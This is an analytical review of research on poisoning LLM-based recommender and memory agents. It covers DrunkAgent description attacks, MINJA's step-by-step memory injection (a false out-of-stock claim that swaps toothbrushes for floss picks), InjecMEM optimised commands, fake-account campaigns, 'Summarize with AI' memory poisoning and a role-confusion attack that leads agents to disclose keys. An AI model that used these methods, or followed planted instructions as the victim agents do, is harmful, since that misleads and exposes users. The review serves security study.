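The table gives HR@1, with the number of customers in brackets.

| Victim system | Dataset | Ordinary description | DrunkAgent description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | CDs and vinyl | 0.051 (5 of 99) | 0.404 (40) |
| AgentCF | Office products | 0.031 (3 of 98) | 0.245 (24) |
| AgentCF | Musical instruments | 0.041 (4 of 97) | 0.227 (22) |
| AgentRAG | CDs and vinyl | 0.051 (5 of 99) | 0.313 (31) |
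| AgentRAG | Office products | 0.051 (5 of 98) | 0.184 (18) |
| AgentRAG | Musical instruments | 0.021 (2 of 97) | 0.134 (13) |
| AgentSEQ | CDs and vinyl | 0.040 (4 of 99) | 0.495 (49) |
| AgentSEQ | Office products | 0.031 (3 of 98) | 0.143 (14) |
| AgentSEQ | Musical instruments | 0.010 (1 of 97) | 0.144 (14) |

The target gained in every row. The biggest gain was on AgentSEQ, where the CD ranked first for 4 customers with the ordinary description and for 49, half the sample, with the DrunkAgent description. Across all nine rows, the target ranked first in 32 of 882 rankings with the ordinary description and in 225 with the DrunkAgent description. These 882 results are not independent, because the same customers appear in the tests of all three systems.

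Yang and colleagues describe AgentRAG as the most robust of the three designs and attribute this to its retrieval step. The CD results fit that claim, but for office products the attack succeeded on fewer customers with AgentSEQ than with AgentRAG, and for instruments the two differ by one customer.

None of the six older text attacks put an item in first place for more than 16 customers in any test. Adding two positive words to the CD's description, which any seller might try, put it first for 2 customers on AgentCF, none on AgentRAG and 2 on AgentSEQ, fewer in each case than with the ordinary description. Having a language model rewrite the description as short praise did slightly better, with 6, 6 and 8 customers. First-place results came close to DrunkAgent's only for office products on AgentSEQ, where a description with stray punctuation marks put the item first for 12 customers, compared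 with 14 for DrunkAgent.

### Comparing the results with a random shuffle

If the shop had shuffled the ten items at random, the target would have come first in about 10% of the rankings and reached the top three in about 30%. With an ordinary description it did much worse, coming first in 3.6% and reaching the top three in 12%.

The most likely reason is that the model is biased towards items at the top of the list, and the ranking prompts put the target last. The ordinary description was also only one line long and contained little that would lead the model to move the item up.

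This low starting point makes the attack look stronger in relative terms. On AgentCF, the CD's first places rose eightfold, from 5 to 40, but 40 is only four times what a random shuffle would produce. In three of the tests, the attack raised a badly placed item only to roughly the level of chance. The item came first for 13 or 14 of 97 or 98 customers, and a shuffle would put it first for about 4 to 16 in 95% of cases.

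This is clearer in the top three positions. The next table gives the number of customers for whom the target reached the top three, and includes the best result from any of the six older attacks.

| Victim system and dataset | Ordinary description | Best older attack | DrunkAgent | Random shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF, CDs | 16 | 32 (typing errors) | 43 | 30 |
| AgentCF, office | 9 | 16 (rewritten as praise) | 25 | 29 |
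| AgentCF, instruments | 11 | 10 (typing errors) | 23 | 29 |
| AgentRAG, CDs | 22 | 26 (typing errors or punctuation) | 33 | 30 |
| AgentRAG, office | 8 | 17 (rewritten as praise) | 21 | 29 |
| AgentRAG, instruments | 10 | 7 (typing errors) | 14 | 29 |
| AgentSEQ, CDs | 15 | 32 (typing errors) | 51 | 30 |
| AgentSEQ, office | 4 | 14 (rewritten as praise) | 15 | 29 |
| AgentSEQ, instruments | 11 | 14 (added praise) | 15 | 29 |

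DrunkAgent put the target in the top three more often than a random shuffle would only on CDs. In the other six tests it did so less often, and over all nine tests the target reached the top three in 27% of rankings, compared with the 30% expected from shuffling. Some older attacks came close to DrunkAgent. On AgentSEQ, ordinary praise put the target in the top three for just one fewer customer than DrunkAgent did, both for office products and for instruments. On AgentCF, typing errors doubled the CD's appearances in the top three from 16 to 32, which is about what a shuffle would give.

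DrunkAgent can do well on first places but poorly on the top three because it rarely puts an item second or third. It placed the target there for at most 3 customers in any test. On AgentCF, the CD missed first place for 59 customers and came second or third for only 3 of them. Random placement among the other nine positions would have put it there for about 13. Yang and colleagues do not report positions below third, but a plausible explanation is that the description's claim to first place either moves the item to the top or has no effect, leaving the item near the bottom, where the prompt listed it.

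NDCG, the measure that rewards higher positions, reflects this pattern. On AgentCF the CD came first for 40 customers, second for 1 and third for 2, so

$$\text{NDCG@3} = \frac{40 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.63 + 2 \times 0.5}{99} \approx 0.42$$

The ordinary description scored 0.11, so the poisoned one raised NDCG@3 almost fourfold. HR@3 rose less, by a factor of 2.7, because nearly all the gain was at first place.

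In the results Yang and colleagues report, DrunkAgent's target item is usually first when it reaches the top three. They write that the attack always pushes the target to the top of the list, but even in the best case, on AgentSEQ, the CD stayed out of the top three for 48 of 99 customers. The attack may still be worthwhile for a seller, since first place attracts the most attention. A measure such as HR@3 understates the effect of this kind of attack, while HR@1 overstates it when the comparison is with a poorly placed item.

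Sampling error is too small to undermine the main CD result. If the 99 customers were a random sample, winning 40 of them would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 31% to 50%, and winning 5 with roughly 2% to 11%. The choice of item is a larger source of doubt, because the nine results apparently cover only one CD, one office product and one instrument accessory. Testing more customers would make the estimates for those three items more precise but would not show how other items would fare.

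### Other items, a stronger model and another platform

Yang and colleagues ran three further tests to see how widely the attack works. They present the results in charts and draw only general conclusions in the text.

In the first, they attached the finished descriptions to other items drawn at random from the same dataset. They report that the promotion carried over to the new items across the three victim systems. They again attribute this to the text's general praise and open claim to top place, which depend little on the original item. If so, a seller could run one search and use the resulting text on many products. Rival sellers could copy the text just as easily, and the tests do not cover a list in which several items claim first place.

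The second test replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo as the model behind the shop. It used only the CD data, because calls to the stronger model were expensive. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack still works on all three systems. But GPT-4 Turbo had also written or repaired every draft during the search. If a language model tends to favour prose like its own, this test would overstate how well the attack transfers.

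The third test moved from shopping to Yelp, where people review restaurants, salons and other local businesses. Tastes there are more subjective and change faster. The sample had 61 users, 552 businesses and 772 interactions. Yang and colleagues report that DrunkAgent again promoted its targets on all three systems. Each user accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the hit ratio, so the test can show that the attack works outside Amazon but gives only a rough idea of how well.

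### What a ten-item list leaves out

Ten candidates is a short list, even for an experiment. Yang and colleagues followed AgentCF's tests in using ten, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could read only a limited amount of text at once. But in AgentCF's tests, one of the ten was a CD that the customer later bought. In the DrunkAgent tests, the target competed with nine random items that the customer had never bought. Many of these would have been poor matches, so a description with broad appeal had weak competition.

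In a real shop, the target would face stronger competition, because the first stage would narrow the catalogue to items that already fit the customer's tastes. The target would also have to get through that stage. Suppose a shop has 100,000 customers and its first stage shortlists the CD for 1,000 of them. At the rates measured on AgentCF, the attack would raise the number of customers who see the CD in first place from about 50 to about 400, and the other 99,000 would never see it. If the first stage compares texts, the new description might change how many customers have the CD on their shortlist, but the search tuned the description only for the ranking prompt.

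Placing the target last, by contrast, makes the test harder for the attacker, because in a real shop the item would sometimes appear near the top of the prompt and benefit from the model's bias toward early items. But the item would also benefit with its ordinary description, so the gap between the poisoned and ordinary descriptions could shrink or grow. Repeating the rankings with the ten items in random order would show which.

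The comparison with a one-line description also needs a better control, since a longer text may help an item without being manipulative. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026), which studies recommender agents without an attacker, offers a model. For CDs that nobody has bought yet, it compares three kinds of item text: the raw catalogue data, a plain rewrite by a language model, and a promotion tailored to each customer. Each version competes against the same candidates in lists of 50 items, across about 1,370 cases. The study concludes that the gains from written promotion do not come from embellishment. A similar control for DrunkAgent would be an honest paragraph about the item, protected from rewriting in the same way.

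Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They used public datasets and simulated agents, and they note that a commercial system has more varied customers, a changing catalogue and far larger memory stores. They leave tests on larger datasets and in working shops to future research.

### A harder test by another team

A later paper, *VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested DrunkAgent on much longer lists to compare it with a new attack that combines a rewritten description with fake accounts. The tests used the same three systems, now running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with 100 customers per dataset. Each list had 100 candidates, including the item the customer actually chose next. The targets were long-tail items, which have few buyers.

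Hao and colleagues report the exposure rate, also called the hit ratio. The table gives DrunkAgent's rate for the top 20. Their definition of success assumes that the target is always among the candidates. If so, randomly shuffling 100 items would give a rate of 0.20.

| Dataset | AgentCF | AgentSEQ | AgentRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.380 |
| Films and television | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
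| Car products | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Musical instruments | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.556 |

Eight of the twelve results are below chance. For car products, DrunkAgent did worse on all three systems than every attack that Hao and colleagues adapted for comparison, including typing errors and fake accounts that bought items at random. For musical instruments, it did better than all of them and put the target in the top 20 for more than half of the customers. The target reached the top ten for 20% to 26% of customers, at least twice the rate expected from a random ordering.

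These results nearly reverse the original ones. Yang and colleagues got their best results with CDs and some of their weakest with instruments, and they found it hardest to promote a CD on AgentRAG. In the later study, AgentRAG was the only system on which the attack promoted a CD at all well. The reversal suggests that the attack's success depends heavily on the particular item and the text written for it, and that neither study shows a stable difference between product categories.

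Hao and colleagues do not give an exposure rate for the target item with its original description. The low figures therefore show that DrunkAgent seldom got the item into the top 20, but not whether it raised or lowered the item's position. Long-tail items may have almost no exposure before an attack, so even a low rate could be an improvement.

Hao and colleagues may have tested a weakened version of DrunkAgent, which could explain the poor results. They say they placed the trigger it generated in the target's description, but they don't mention the instructions that stop the item agent from rewriting it. In the original experiments, the trigger without those instructions won only 7 of 99 customers on AgentCF.

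Another of their experiments shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Hao and colleagues also built versions of the three systems in which only customers' memories change. Each item's description is fixed, so the seller's text stays in place word for word and needs no protection. The CD description still failed to lift the item, with DrunkAgent's exposure rates only 0.030 on AgentCF, 0.051 on AgentSEQ and 0.040 on AgentRAG. For films and television, the rates were 0.100, 0.110 and 0.240.

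The remaining possible causes are the longer list, the different model and the choice of targets. The search had tuned DrunkAgent's text to beat nine rivals, not 99. The obscurity of the targets probably matters less, because most items in the original samples also had about one buyer each. Hao and colleagues changed all these conditions at once, so their results cannot show how much each one contributed.

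In a larger test on the CD data, with 500 customers instead of 100, DrunkAgent's exposure rate in the top 20 averaged 0.059 over the three systems. The average with 100 customers was 0.14, but almost all of that came from the single high result on AgentRAG.

The GuardAgent study can't be used to check these rates. Yang and colleagues ran DrunkAgent on musical instruments and Yelp, but they kept only the successful attacks because they wanted to train and test a detector. They don't report how many attempts failed, which a seller would need to know.

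## Injecting records through ordinary queries and interactions

A seller can rewrite only their own listings, but many agents also learn from their users, and an attacker needs only an account to exploit this. Such an agent keeps an experience memory and adds the records most similar to a new request to the prompt as examples to imitate. If all customers share one memory, the agent can follow a record from the attacker's session when it serves someone else.

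Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build an attack called MINJA (memory injection attack). In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, they tested it on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent. None of these ranks items by reading profile memories, so none is a recommender agent. The shopping agent comes closest, because it chooses and buys a product for a shopper.

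### Swapping a toothbrush for floss picks

The shopping agent, RAP, works in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products. It reads a request, writes short thoughts between searches and clicks, and then buys a product. Before it starts, it retrieves the three past records whose request embeddings are closest to the new request's embedding.

In the example that Dong and colleagues print in full, the attacker wants shoppers who ask for a toothbrush to get floss picks instead. "Toothbrush" is the victim term $v$, and a particular brand of floss picks is the target term $t$. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, and cannot touch other shoppers' requests. They aim to get this record into memory:

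$$(a_v,\ [\,b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}\,])$$

The first part, $a_v$, is an ordinary request that contains the victim term. Here the request is for a blue, U-shaped children's toothbrush for sensitive teeth, costing less than $120. The last part, $R_{a_t}$, is the reasoning and actions the agent would produce if the shopper had asked for floss picks.

The bridging steps $b_{v,t}$ come between them and give a reason for switching from one product to the other. Here the reason is a false claim that toothbrushes are always out of stock, so the agent should search for the floss picks directly. The claim doesn't depend on the brush's colour, size or price, so it fits any toothbrush request.

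The attacker can type the request, but the rest of the record has to come from the agent. They obtain it in stages:

1. The attacker submits the toothbrush request with a note added at the end, which Dong and colleagues call the indication prompt. The note tells the agent to think before searching and dictates what to think. The agent writes the false claim about stock, searches for the floss picks, compares packs at $9.65 and $3.69, and buys the cheaper one.
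2. The attacker submits the same request with the last part of the note removed. The closest record in memory is now the one from the previous stage, so the agent retrieves it and repeats its reasoning.
3. The attacker keeps cutting the note, five times in all for shopping requests, until only the plain request remains. The agent still begins with the claim about stock, because the examples it retrieves begin that way.

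In symbols, the request shrinks while the response keeps the same form:

$$[a_v, r_1, \dots, r_n] \rightarrow [a_v, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}] \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow a_v$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the parts of the note. The final record pairs an innocent request with the attacker's reasoning. Retrieval compares only the requests, so the record matches a real shopper's toothbrush request about as well as a genuine one would. Anyone who read the whole record would still find the false claim about stock.

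RAP saves a record only if the agent carried out the request correctly, which the shopper can judge by looking at what it bought. This check offers little protection here, because the attacker is the shopper in their own session and can approve the floss picks.

The attack takes 90 sessions for each pair of products. Dong and colleagues used 15 different starting requests and sent each one to the agent six times, once in full and once after each of five cuts. In a real shop, the sessions would cost about $330 if every one ended with a $3.69 purchase, but a seller promoting their own product would get much of that money back.

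### How often the substitution worked

Dong and colleagues tested nine victim–target pairs in each setting. The injection success rate is the share of the attacker's requests that led the agent to produce the intended reasoning. The attack success rate is the share of other users' later requests containing the victim term that did the same. The last column gives the change in performance on requests that don't mention the victim term.

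| Agent and substitution | Model | Injection success | Attack success | Change on other requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent, products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| Shopping agent, products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Health-records agent, patients (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| Health-records agent, medicines (eICU data) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
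| Question-answering agent, wrong answers (MMLU data) | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Question-answering agent, wrong answers (MMLU data) | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

For the shopping agent, these rates come to 209 of 270 test requests with GPT-4 and 267 of 270 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4, the success rate ranged from 57% to 97% across the nine product pairs. An attack counts as successful if the response contains the attacker's reasoning, so the number of shoppers who would have ended up with the wrong product may be lower.

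The attack disrupted normal use only in the question-answering agent, which lost about one correct answer in ten. The attacker made this agent shift its multiple-choice answer by four letters whenever a certain word appeared. Dong and colleagues suggest that the agent retrieved too few genuine examples to keep its other answers accurate. When they had it retrieve eight records instead of five, the loss fell to 4.4 points.

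The gradual shortening seems to matter less than its prominence in the method suggests. In a test with three pairs of medicines, removing it cut injection success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success fell only from 87.8% to 82.2%. Bridging steps and a blunt instruction accounted for most of the attack's success in that setting.

The state of the memory also favoured the attacker. RAP began with an empty store, and the 50 ordinary requests that Dong and colleagues mixed in with the attack were unrelated to the victim term, so when a test shopper asked for a toothbrush, every toothbrush record in memory came from the attacker. The procedure also saves a record at each stage of shortening, so the poisoned records could outnumber the genuine ones.

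Dong and colleagues varied the number of ordinary requests added to memory. With GPT-4o, the attack on the shopping agent succeeded about 98% of the time with either 25 or 100 requests, but success on patient records fell from 69% to 31%. They suggest the rate fell because questions about patients are short and similar, so a search for one patient often retrieves records about another. Shopping requests usually centre on the product, which may be why unrelated purchases did little to crowd out the attacker's records.

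Competing attacks can also make each other less effective. MINJA's success rate fell from 50% to 30% for one pair of patients and from 87% to 70% for one pair of medicines when another attack had already poisoned the health agent's memory with a different pair. Rival sellers in the same shop might weaken each other's attacks similarly.

### When memory already holds genuine records

An established shop would already have many records of people buying toothbrushes. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested how genuine records affect MINJA, again with a health-records agent. Their attacker tried to make a question about one patient's last stay in intensive care return another patient's data. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attacker's note and sent two requests per attack, the second with a shorter note.

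With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. In a second test, the memory already held six genuine records. Four were general health questions, and two concerned the same patient but asked about something else. Success dropped to between 6% and 7% on GPT-4o mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the number of attack requests to four made no significant difference.

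The two models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. GPT-4o mini rarely received the poisoned records. Llama accepted almost all of the attacker's instructions during injection but later followed the genuine examples.

Retrieving more records helped the attacker. When the agent retrieved five records instead of three, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 13% on Llama. With ten, the rates were higher but still below half, at 38% and 27%. The store held six genuine records and four attack records, so if it held nothing else, retrieving ten put the whole memory in the prompt.

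The retrieval method probably exaggerated the protection. The agent compared texts by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so each character of the attacker's leftover note moved a poisoned record further from a plain question. If the agent had picked three of the ten records at random, at least one would have been poisoned 83% of the time. The injection rate on GPT-4o mini was only 26%, and in this study that rate seems to reflect whether the agent retrieved a poisoned record.

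A full MINJA attack would remove the note completely and use many more requests. The re-test therefore shows that a few relevant records can defeat a weak version of the attack, but not how many would be needed to defeat the original. It also covers only one pair of patients, and the number of trials is unclear because rates such as 52.94% cannot come from 50 attempts.

Genuine records appear to protect an agent mainly when they concern the same subject as the victim's request. Two records about the right patient, along with four general ones, nearly stopped the weak attack, but a hundred unrelated purchases barely affected the full attack on the shopping agent. A shopping agent would probably be best protected for common products and least protected for new or obscure types. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defense for agent memory, gives a formal bound on how much genuine records dilute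 an attack.

### Planting a record in a single interaction

A platform might notice someone sending the same request over and over. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, reduced the attack to one message. They tested it on MemoryOS and MemGPT, two memory systems for conversational agents. The message joins two pieces of text:

$$q_{\text{adv}} = q_{\text{anchor}} \oplus c_{\text{adv}}$$

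The anchor $q_{\text{anchor}}$ gets the record retrieved whenever someone asks about a chosen topic, and the command $c_{\text{adv}}$ makes the model give a fixed reply once the record is in its prompt.

MemoryOS sorts older exchanges into groups by topic. To decide whether an exchange $p$ belongs in a group $g$, it combines similarity of meaning with shared keywords:

$$\text{sim}(p, g) = \lambda \cos\big(E(p), E(\sigma(g))\big) + (1 - \lambda)\, f(p, \sigma(g))$$

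Here $\sigma(g)$ is the group's summary, $E$ turns text into an embedding, $f$ measures keyword overlap, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The anchor raises both terms by naming the topic and its main keywords, then listing many of the things people ask about. For health, it lists dozens of symptoms and treatments, which places its embedding near the centre of the topic. The attacker can write it without any knowledge of the embedding model.

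The command is harder to produce. It has to work wherever the record lands in a long prompt and whatever other memories surround it. Tian and colleagues wrote 13 imitation prompts, between 372 and 1,958 words long, and searched for a short string that works across all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{(i,p)}\left[-\log P\big(y_\star \mid C_{i,p}(c)\big)\right]$$

$C_{i,p}(c)$ is imitation prompt $i$ with the command $c$ inserted at position $p$, and $y_\star$ is the reply the attacker wants. The loss resembles DrunkAgent's, but averaged over many prompts and positions. This search uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, so the attacker needs its weights, whereas DrunkAgent asked GPT-4 to revise readable text.

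Tian and colleagues inserted one poisoned exchange into a MemoryOS store already filled with conversations on 19 topics, then asked about the target topic. The agent retrieved the poisoned record for 61% of the first questions after the injection. Over the first 50 questions the rate was 35%, because new exchanges on the topic competed with it. An ordinary paragraph about the topic was retrieved almost as often at first (58%) but only 9% of the time over 50 questions, so the poisoned record's main advantage is that it continues to be retrieved as new exchanges accumulate.

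Overall, the agent retrieved the record 46.5% of the time and gave the fixed reply in 76.6% of those cases, so the attack succeeded end to end 35.6% of the time. The 46.5% matches the average of the retrieval rates over 1, 10 and 50 questions. Using the 50-question rate alone would put end-to-end success nearer 27%. End-to-end success was 18.1% on MemGPT with a command optimised for MemoryOS. Simpler injected instructions and strings optimised for a single fixed prompt never produced the reply.

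The attacker needs the model's weights, which limits who is at risk. A command optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, worked on a fine-tuned copy but failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Optimising on two sizes together raised success on those versions to 37% and 64%, counting only cases where the agent retrieved the record. A command trained on Qwen and Mistral still failed every time on Llama. An attacker who doesn't know which model the agent uses can join commands for several families into one string. This worked on all three families, but the attacker needs weights for each.

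The reply in these tests was an insulting refusal to answer. The method accepts any fixed reply, so a seller could try a product name instead, but the tests don't show how well that would work in a recommender.

Tian and colleagues also say they designed the attack mainly for systems that keep the original text of an exchange. A string that depends on exact tokens would probably not survive AgentCF's rewriting.

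### Fake customers in a shared item memory

MINJA and InjecMEM require the attacker and the victim to share a memory store. Dong and colleagues suggest that where memories are private, an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but that takes far more than ordinary access. If a recommender keeps only private profiles, attackers with ordinary access can spoil only their own recommendations.

An attacker has even less control over the input in AgentCF, where customers don't type requests and an account's only input is what it buys. The attacker therefore has nowhere to put MINJA's note. But a fake customer's purchases still reach the shared item memories, through which Zhang and colleagues meant preferences to spread.

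Hao and colleagues first measured how widely text from one account's memory spreads to others. They added an artificial customer to AgentCF's CD data and wrote four marker phrases into its memory, three of them ordinary-sounding praise for music. They removed the account after one round of purchases and reflection. At that point, 2% of the 100 real customers had at least one of the phrases in their memories. By the fifth round, 38% had had at least one in memory at some point, compared with about 2% in a run without the artificial customer.

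The phrases spread through shared purchases. Among customers who had a CD in common with the artificial one, 34% ended up with memories that matched its claim. The rate was 26% among customers one step further away and 7% among the rest. When Hao and colleagues repeated the test with the same purchases but without the phrases, no customer adopted the claim. Once a phrase had entered a customer's memory, it was still there in about 80% of later checks, even though AgentCF rewrites that memory each round.

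These results show that the channel exists, but a real attacker couldn't write phrases directly into an account's memory. In VirusCascade, an attack by Hao and colleagues, the fake accounts can only buy items, and the seller can also rewrite the target item's description.

DrunkAgent tries to stop the item agent from learning. VirusCascade instead supplies material that reflection is likely to keep. A language model reads the listings of ten popular items and summarises why people like them. It then works those reasons into a description of the target item that is under about 50 words.

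Each fake account buys a few of the popular items and then the target, making at most six purchases in an order that looks like a natural drift in taste. In an example that Hao and colleagues give, an account moves from a popular chair to a lumbar cushion to the target. To choose the path, the attacker gives each step from item $i$ to item $j$ a cost and looks for the cheapest route:

$$c(i, j) = \alpha\, d_{\text{sem}}(i, j) + (1 - \alpha)\, d_{\text{beh}}(i \rightarrow j)$$

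The first distance measures how different the two listings are, and the second measures how odd it would seem for a shopper to go from one to the other. Hao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so similarity between items counts most. When the fake customer buys the target, reflection can write a coherent set of tastes into its memory.

The main tests used five fake accounts alongside 100 real customers. The table shows the share of real customers who had the target in their top 20 of 100 candidates. As before, the share expected by chance is 0.20.

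| Version of the attack | CDs: AgentCF | CDs: AgentSEQ | CDs: AgentRAG | Films: AgentCF | Films: AgentSEQ | Films: AgentRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.374 | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.380 |
| Planned purchases, original description | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.170 | 0.230 | 0.220 |
| New description, random purchases | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.141 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.110 |
| Full attack, item memories frozen | 0.152 | 0.283 | 0.202 | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.390 |

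Fake customers had little effect on their own. When the CD kept its original description, their planned purchases put it in the top 20 for at most a tenth of real customers. Hao and colleagues conclude that the planned purchases usually contribute more than the new description, but their table is evenly split. Removing the new description weakened the attack more on CDs, while removing the planned purchases weakened it more on films.

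The last row, where item memories are frozen, is the best test of shared memory. With them frozen, a fake account's purchases have no obvious way to affect a real customer, so any remaining effect probably comes from the description. On CDs, freezing the item memories removed 39% to 63% of the target's exposure, which suggests that much of the attack passed through them. On films, freezing them made almost no difference.

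In the film results, the same description did far worse when item memories could change and the fake accounts bought at random. Random buyers may fill the target's memory with unrelated tastes and spoil a good description. If so, planned purchases would help mainly by leaving the description's message intact.

The weaker attacks that Hao and colleagues ran for comparison give a rough idea of how often the targets were recommended before any attack. For the CD on AgentCF, none of the ten put it in the top 20 for more than 9% of customers. It probably started near the bottom, so 37% would be a real gain. For a car product on AgentSEQ, nine of the ten weaker attacks, including typing errors, reached between 31% and 48%. The product probably ranked fairly well already, which makes VirusCascade's 55% less impressive.

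Getting the target into the top ten was harder. Across CDs, films and car products, the full attack did this for 12% of customers on average, compared with 10% by chance. Musical instruments were the exception, at 51% to 58%.

Using more fake accounts also increases the target's exposure. On CDs with AgentCF, exposure in the top 20 was 0.171 with three accounts, 0.374 with five, and 0.433 with twelve. When Hao and colleagues kept five fake accounts but raised the number of real customers from 100 to 500, average exposure across the three systems dropped from 0.46 to 0.12. The effect also faded over 20 rounds of ordinary purchases, though it didn't disappear. An attacker in a large shop would probably need many more accounts and have to keep them buying.

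Newer designs may let fake customers influence more users, though this is an inference. A few accounts with the same invented history could create a pattern in AMEM4Rec's global pool that the system retrieves for unrelated users, and MemRec could spread the theme of a fake purchase to neighbouring users and items. A recommender that takes typed requests and keeps one experience memory for all customers would also be vulnerable to MINJA's method, much as the shopping agent was.

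## Planting false user preferences through posts, pages and links

An attacker with an ordinary account can change another customer's private profile without having access to it. The attacker publishes or sends text that the customer's agent will read, such as a web page, a social post, an email or the text inside a link.

Most of the evidence comes from general assistants and personal agents. The exception is the Like Trap, an attack on a social-media recommender. Even there, the recommender ranks posts by comparing embeddings, and the language model reads the feed.

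### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to an AI assistant. The link's web address contains a request that the assistant loads into its input box and may act on at once. A reader who clicks the button expects a summary of the page. In the cases that Microsoft (2026) described in February as "AI recommendation poisoning", the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted or preferred source.

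When a user clicks a link that submits a false preference as a request, an assistant that keeps memories between conversations may save it alongside the user's real preferences and draw on it weeks later when the user asks which product to buy. The method differs from indirect prompt injection because the request arrives where the user normally types, so an assistant that distrusts instructions in web pages but obeys its user will probably follow it. In MINJA, the query-based attack on shared memory, the attacker submits the harmful request instead of the victim.

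Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Every case involved a real business, and one of the companies sold security products. In most of the examples Microsoft prints, the companies ask the assistant to treat a site as an authority on some topic. The most aggressive examples add marketing copy, including product features.

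Sellers need no technical skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a code package that adds the buttons to a website. Promoters of these tools present them as a way to build a presence in the memory of AI assistants. CiteMET's author told de Wet (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026) that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

Microsoft's report counts attempts but has no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or how many later recommended the company. In its demonstration, an assistant saved an invented website to its memories as a trusted source. The report's story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is also invented. Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer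 reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

The 50 is a count of different wordings, so it doesn't measure how many people received them. Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, points out that each button affects only the assistant of the person who clicks it, and doesn't guarantee a citation even there. A poisoned item description in a recommender can reach far more people.

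A page can also plant a memory without a special link. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) examines general agents whose user gives them a document or page and asks a harmless question about it. This text also contains an unrelated rule, which the agent may save while answering. In the paper's example, the user later asks the agent to create a calendar event, and the saved rule makes it invite an account the attacker controls.

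### A quoted preference that changes owner

A filter can look for requests to remember something. In October, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduced the Role Grounding Attack in *Is it my preference?*. The attack contains no such request and need not include any false statement. They tested it on general agents that choose between tools.

The attack takes place on social platforms such as Moltbook, where AI agents share experiences. The attacker's agent publishes a post recommending a tool. To support the recommendation, it quotes a conversation with its owner, in which the speaker labelled "user" expresses a preference for the tool. The post openly names its publisher. When another agent reads the post, its memory system records that "the user" prefers the tool, but in that memory "the user" means the reading agent's own owner.

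Let $v$ be the preference, $a$ the victim's agent and $a^{*}$ the attacker's agent, and let $\omega(\cdot)$ give the person whom an agent serves. The correct record and the one that the victim's agent saves are

$$\text{correct: } (v,\ \omega(a^{*})) \qquad\qquad \text{saved: } (v,\ \omega(a))$$

To record whose preference it is, the memory system has to identify the publisher and then work out that "user" in the quotation means the publisher's owner. The attack makes this harder by attributing the preference to the publisher's owner instead of the publisher and by placing it inside a quoted conversation. With the full attack, only 18% of the entries saved by one memory system, Mem0, named the right person, but the figure rose above 92% when Bu and colleagues removed either element.

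A shopping assistant for the CD shop could make a similar mistake. It might read a post in which another agent reports that its owner always buys vinyl from a particular seller, and then save that preference in its own customer's profile.

Bu and colleagues built a simulated platform for the tests and combined five memory systems with six language models. After reading the posts, each agent handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers and weather, choosing from ten similar tools each time. An agent choosing at random would pick the attacker's tool 10% of the time. In a check without manipulation, the agents spread their choices widely, though one shopping tool received 32% of them.

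In a second version of the attack, the post also plants a preference for more accurate results. The attacker's tool has an optional field for sensitive information, such as an email address or an access key, and its description links filling it in to better accuracy. This version succeeds only if the agent chooses the tool and provides the information. The table gives success rates for both versions, averaged over the five memory systems.

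| Model behind the agent | Chose the attacker's tool | Chose the tool and disclosed the information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 90.5% | 46.9% |
| All six | 92.4% | 69.6% |

The two OpenAI models disclosed information much less often than the other models, but they chose the attacker's tool nearly as often. Attacks on tool choice succeeded an average of 78% of the time with the Hindsight memory system and 99% with Mem0.

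The stored records show that the attack works because the preference is attributed to the wrong person. When an entry wrongly attributed the preference to the victim's owner and left out the attacker, the agent chose the attacker's tool 93% to 96% of the time. When the entry named the right owner, the rate fell to 8% to 9%, about what chance would produce, so agents could ignore a preference they knew was a stranger's.

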